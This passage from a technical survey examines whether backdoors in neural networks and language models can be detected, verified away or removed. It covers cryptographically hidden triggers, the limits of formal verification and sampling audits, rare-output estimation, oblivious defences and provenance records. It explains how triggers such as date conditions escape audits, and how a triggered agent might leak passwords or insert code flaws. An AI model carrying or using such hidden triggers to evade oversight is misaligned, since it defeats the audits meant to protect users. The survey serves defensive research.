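These attackers choose the random numbers, edit the finished weights or add a program before obfuscation, so they all control more of the process than someone who only puts poisoned documents on the web. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data would probably not meet their definition, because statistical defences can detect its traces. A customer can block the attack on random Fourier features by supplying the random numbers and verifying that the company used them.

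A clean reference model helps against some of these backdoors but not others. Eggen and colleagues' backdoored network differs from its original only in the output layer, so an auditor with both copies would see the change immediately. An auditor with the original would also see Choudhary and colleagues' edits immediately, but both groups assume that the auditor doesn't have it. With random Fourier features, there is no original because the attacker tampered with the random numbers before training. The auditor could train an honest model on the same data, but its hidden weights would be drawn at random again, so they would all differ from the audited model's.

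Ordinary training is a harder obstacle for the theory, because developers normally train every layer of a network, while the two white-box proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues need hidden layers that keep their random starting weights. Whether such a backdoor could survive full training is an open question. The signature check usually survives further training because it stays inactive on every input the developer can produce, and inactive parts get no gradient. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network has an equivalent version on which gradient descent has no effect, but that version takes a majority vote among three copies of the network, which an auditor with the weights would almost certainly notice. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in some configurations but not reliably.

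No white-box proof covers a language model trained and released in the usual way. The theorem for obfuscated models requires an obfuscation step that nobody applies to such models. The proof by Choudhary and colleagues covers Vision Transformers, but the backdoor changes only the last few layers, and Eggen and colleagues note that the proof depends on ReLU neurons, which are no longer used in many newer networks. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic backdoors into transformer language models that no efficient search can set off without the key, although an auditor with the weights may still be able to tell that the model contains something hidden.

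That last result shows that an auditor may be able to find a backdoor but not its trigger. If the trigger has to pass a cryptographic check, gradient search and trigger reconstruction will fail to produce it, even with more computing power. Examining the weights may still reveal the check, as it did in the hash network.

### What an auditor can conclude

Suppose an efficient test wrongly flags 1% of honestly trained models. If a backdoor is undetectable, the test also flags about 1% of the models that contain it, so a flag is no evidence of that backdoor. Adding more tests doesn't help, because a series of efficient tests is itself an efficient test, and the theorem applies to it too. A future detector can get around this only if it is too slow to count as efficient, uses information that the theorem assumes the auditor lacks, or breaks the underlying assumption.

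The order of the claims is important. The proofs establish that there is a backdoor $B$ that defeats every efficient test $A$:

$$\exists B\ \forall A:\ \text{Adv}_B(A) \le \text{negl}(n).$$

The proofs do not establish this for every $B$. Many backdoors leave traces, and Zeng and colleagues' statistical detector flagged most of their own edits. A theorem protects an attacker only if they use a construction it covers, and nobody has published a construction for language models in current use that hides both the backdoor and its trigger. Attackers who poison training data or edit a few neurons have no such guarantee, and tests can still find their backdoors.

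## What can be guaranteed without finding the trigger

A proof that a model never misbehaves would cover every trigger, including those that no search can find. Let $M(x)$ be the text that a model writes in response to input $x$ at temperature 0, $V$ its vocabulary and $F$ a set of forbidden outputs. The ideal certificate is then

$$\forall x \in V^{\le n}:\ M(x) \notin F,$$

where $V^{\le n}$ contains every input of up to $n$ tokens. To issue it, an auditor has to define $F$, find an argument that covers every input, and finish the computation in a reasonable time.

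### Defining the forbidden outputs and covering the inputs

A program can easily check whether an output contains a particular command. But no program can decide for all code whether it is secure, and harmfulness has no complete formal definition. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an oracle, which can be any deterministic program that judges a finished response. Its guarantees hold only relative to the chosen oracle, so if the oracle is a scanner for security flaws, they do not cover flaws that the scanner misses.

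An auditor looking for hidden triggers doesn't know the payload, so they have to forbid anything it might be. If they forbid every command that downloads a file, a clean coding agent will break the rule in its normal work and can't get a certificate either. The definition of forbidden behavior would also have to account for what the user asked for, because whether a download is acceptable depends on that.

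There are also far too many inputs to check one by one, so a proof has to cover huge groups of them at once. Many verification tools for image classifiers let each pixel vary between two values, then calculate the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer up to the output. If these ranges show that the correct class always scores highest, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool splits the problem into cases and tries again with narrower ranges.

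This method works poorly on text because tokens are isolated points in embedding space. A range wide enough to include all of them also includes countless vectors that correspond to no token, and training has never constrained the model's behavior on those vectors.

### How hard verification is

In a network of ReLU neurons, each neuron is either on or off for a given input. For any one on-off pattern, the network is a linear function, and a standard program can quickly check whether an input with that pattern leads to a forbidden output. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, possible patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that deciding whether any input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. It also introduced a solver that avoids checking many of the patterns separately. The solver handled networks about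 ten times as large as earlier tools could, and was tested on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

Deciding whether a network has a bad input is NP-complete. If someone finds a bad input, anyone can confirm it by running the network on it once. But most complexity theorists believe that some clean networks have no short proof that they are clean.

For transformers, the difficulty depends on how long the input may be. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that accept or reject a text, and asked whether any text makes a given transformer accept. For some idealised transformers and texts of any length, no algorithm can answer this in every case. With a length limit $n$, the problem becomes solvable, and it is NP-complete if running time is measured against $n$ itself. It is also solvable without a length limit if the transformer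 computes with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, but solving it can still take exponential time or longer.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, show that even the shortest text a small transformer accepts can be extremely long. They use a simplified design in which each attention head attends to exactly one position. One example accepts a text only if it lists all the four-bit numbers in order, from 0000 to 1111, with suitable symbols in between. A version for 40-bit numbers would need only a modestly larger transformer, but the shortest text it accepts would have over a trillion entries. In a more elaborate construction, the transformer's size grows as a power of $k$, while the shortest text it accepts has at least $2^{2^k}$ symbols, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for $k = 6$.

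No real model can read a text that long, so an attacker couldn't use such a trigger. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained model may be much easier to verify, but nobody has yet found a practical way to take advantage of that. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that current verification tools largely cannot handle transformers, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports only a few known attempts to verify them.

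One alternative is to translate the transformer into an automaton, a simpler machine that is easier to analyse. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), this requires tables whose size grows as $|V|^{2\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the length at which the method cuts off strings. For GPT-2's vocabulary and strings of three tokens, the tables would need about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ entries.

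### The largest models with formal proofs

The size of the largest verified model depends on how many inputs the proof has to cover, and proofs about all inputs cover only tiny models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers without feed-forward layers, whose only task was to pick the largest of several numbers. Understanding how a model did this made the proofs shorter. The main obstacle to going further was that many small approximation errors added up and had no pattern to exploit.

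*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which verification tools are tested on larger networks. The 2026 tasks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, and a Vision Transformer. In a typical task, a tool must prove that a classifier gives the same answer when each pixel of one image changes by at most a small amount. Such a proof covers an enormous number of inputs, but all of them are close to that image.

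Wadhwa and colleagues can work with language models of up to 70 billion parameters because they prove limits on the probability of an acceptable response for one prompt at a time. Their program, BEAVER, explores the possible responses as a branching tree, starting with the most probable, and tracks how much probability it has accounted for. Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.7, the forbidden ones have 0.1, and the remaining 0.2 is unexplored. The true probability of an acceptable response must then lie between 0.7 and 0.9. The limits are valid whenever the program stops, and they get closer together the longer it runs.

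| Work | Largest model | Inputs that one proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* | One-layer transformer | All inputs to a toy task |
| VNN-COMP 2026 (Ladner and colleagues) | Image classifiers such as VGG-16 (set as a task) | Typically, small changes to one image |
| BEAVER (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Language model with 70 billion parameters | One prompt |

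BEAVER is good at showing that a model is unsafe. With the same computing budget, it certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling responses. But it only finds rare responses to a prompt the auditor supplies. If that prompt does not contain the trigger, BEAVER may correctly certify the response as safe even though the model has a backdoor. Repeating the proof with each vocabulary entry inserted into the prompt would still miss triggers made of several tokens, as a vocabulary scan does.

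A proof also depends on the arithmetic, because many verification methods are based on exact real arithmetic, while computers round. A result close to the limit can therefore change with the software or hardware. Earlier editions of the contest allowed for this with a small tolerance, but Ladner and colleagues explain that two tools could then both count as correct even if one proved a property and the other refuted it. A certificate covers one model file in one numerical format, not a quantized copy of the model or the code around it.

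### What a million clean samples show

When a proof is out of reach, an auditor can sample. Setting the chance that $n$ independent samples all miss misbehaviour with rate $p$ to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a million clean samples, the auditor can therefore say that the model misbehaves on at most about three inputs in a million. Even without an attacker, this may not be good enough. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still produce 3,000 bad outputs daily.

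The bound applies only to the distribution $D$ from which the auditor drew the samples. What it limits is a weighted sum,

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) \in F] = \sum_{x} D(x)\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) \in F],$$

in which a triggered input $x^*$ counts only with its weight $D(x^*)$. If that weight is $10^{-20}$, the model can misbehave on $x^*$ every time without noticeably affecting the sum. The attacker, who knows the trigger, doesn't draw inputs from $D$ but sends $x^*$. For that request, the probability of misbehaviour is close to 1, however many clean samples the auditor collected.

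Ruling out a trigger by sampling at random from all possible strings is impractical. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a particular five-token string has a probability of about $1.3 \times 10^{-26}$, so lowering the bound on the trigger's probability to that level would take about $2.3 \times 10^{26}$ samples. Sampling realistic prompts can be even less effective. Requests dated 2026 will never set off a trigger that requires the year 2027, however many are tested.

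### Estimating probabilities too low to sample

Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of a bad output without first observing one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for doing this on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token, with a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

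Their more accurate methods use importance sampling. Instead of the original distribution $p$, the program samples from a distribution $q$ that makes the rare token $t$ more likely, and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

If $q$ makes an input a million times as likely, a hit on that input counts as a millionth of a hit. The program uses gradients to find a good $q$, but it still has to come across an input that produces the token, and trigger searches have the same difficulty.

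The other approach needs no such input. The program records the model's final running vector for each of 65,536 ordinary inputs and splits each vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and counts how many would produce the rare token. This method was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

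Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that do not search for inputs, such as estimating how often a model that computes a cryptographic hash will output a particular value. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. In principle, the same approach could reveal that a model has a cryptographically locked trigger, because it requires understanding how the model checks for the trigger but not knowing the trigger itself.

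A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), points out that input searches often return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which an auditor could easily mistake for a clean result. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of likelier steps, just as a probability of one in a billion can be broken into nine successive steps of one in ten. At each step, the program keeps the vectors that come closest to producing the token and generates variations of them. This method mostly matched or beat recombining vectors when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, as they arguably should be in a safety audit, recombining could do better because it tends to overestimate.

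Neither study tested a backdoor, and methods based on final running vectors may not detect one. They use only the output embeddings and the vectors from ordinary inputs. A well-hidden trigger barely changes either, so the estimate will be nearly the same for the backdoored model and the clean one. A random five-token trigger is also about $10^{17}$ times rarer than the rarest token in these tests, which had a probability of one in a billion. The methods give only estimates, with no guarantee that the true probability isn't higher.

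### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender could also try to make a model safe without finding out whether it has a backdoor. The 2018 defence by Liu and colleagues deletes dormant neurons and then fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning alone hardly changes neurons that are inactive on the training examples, so a backdoor in dormant neurons can survive it. If the attacker has used neurons that are also active on ordinary inputs, deletion alone fails, but fine-tuning may overwrite the backdoor.

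Neither step is guaranteed to work, and the evidence from language models is mixed. Fine-tuning removed some *Sleeper Agents*-style backdoors but not others, and deleting feed-forward neurons would not have undone the changes Jane Street made to attention weights in its large models. The backdoors that Zeng and colleagues put into dormant neurons are the most obvious targets for this defence, but an attacker who expected it could choose more active neurons.

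Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that removal can work even against undetectable backdoors, under certain conditions. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen. The idea comes from an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds numbers modulo $N$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, one can pick a random number $u$ and use the program three times:

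$$x + y = (x + u) + (y - u).$$

The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most about 45%, so the result is right more often than not. After many repetitions with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct, even if nobody knows which inputs are faulty.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that predict a number from $d$ input numbers. If the true relationship is close to linear, the defender never needs the model's answer on the suspicious input $x^*$. The defender picks two random points $x$ and $x'$ on a line with $x^*$, asks the suspicious model $\tilde f$ about those, and extends the line:

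$$x^* = x + s\,(x' - x), \qquad \hat y = \tilde f(x) + s\,\bigl(\tilde f(x') - \tilde f(x)\bigr).$$

The defender chooses the points so that each one, on its own, looks like a random input. An attacker can't have corrupted many such inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate, and the defender can check the model's accuracy on a modest random sample. Repeating the procedure and taking the median removes the effect of the few corrupted points, and the defender doesn't need access to the weights.

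The method loses accuracy because extending the line magnifies errors. In the basic version, the guaranteed error can be up to $20d$ times that of the original model, where $d$ is the number of input numbers. With 100 input numbers, if the original model is accurate to within 0.001 on nearly all inputs, the cleaned predictions are guaranteed to be accurate only to within 2. The method also works for polynomials, but the error then grows much faster with the degree.

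For some yes-or-no questions, including those that a shallow decision tree can answer, the defender can build a complete clean model. The defender uses the suspicious model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates their weights from trusted examples. This can be much faster than learning from scratch with the best known methods.

These guarantees require that the true answers have a simple mathematical form and that the inputs follow a known distribution, which is uniform in the main theorems. The right continuation of a text is not close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of its tokens, and nobody knows how to replace a prompt with random prompts whose answers can be combined to recover the original answer. Having a trusted model paraphrase each request would be a loose equivalent. It would break up many exact trigger phrases, but a trigger that depends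 on the meaning or the date would still work. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

### Signatures, lineage and repeatable training

Records of where a model came from can rule out some kinds of tampering without any test of the model itself. The simplest is a digital signature on the model file, which proves who released the file and that nobody has changed it since. A signature would expose an altered copy that someone uploads under the developer's name, but it doesn't prove that the file is safe, because an employee could have edited the weights before the developer signed the file.

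A lineage record lists the base model, the training data and every later modification, ideally with a hash for each. Zeng and colleagues recommend that download sites show a model's origin and audit status before download, and that customers ask vendors for the declared base model, the modifications and the audit evidence. They also warn that a model's popularity is not evidence of its safety. A reliable record tells an auditor which clean reference to compare the model with, but if the developer wrote the record and nobody has verified it, the auditor has to trust the developer.

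An auditor could check such a record if the training were repeatable. If the developer publishes the data, the code and the random numbers, someone else can run the training again and compare the weights. This would expose an edit made after training but not poisoned data, because the second run would reproduce the backdoor. Repeating all of the training also takes about as much computation as the original run. Rerunning only a few stretches between saved checkpoints takes less, but if there are 100 stretches and the auditor repeats 10 at random, tampering confined to one stretch has a 90% chance of going undetected.

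Exact agreement is also hard to achieve. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order. Unless the developer fixes the order, an auditor has to accept small differences, and a small edit could go undetected among them.

Users can also limit the damage without knowing anything about the weights. Zeng and colleagues advise keeping passwords and production systems out of an agent's reach and requiring approval before it runs commands or sends data. If software outside the model blocks all network access, the agent can't send a password to an attacker, whatever the trigger is. Blocking a permission protects only against payloads that need it. It wouldn't stop a coding assistant from inserting a subtle security flaw, which requires only permission to write code.
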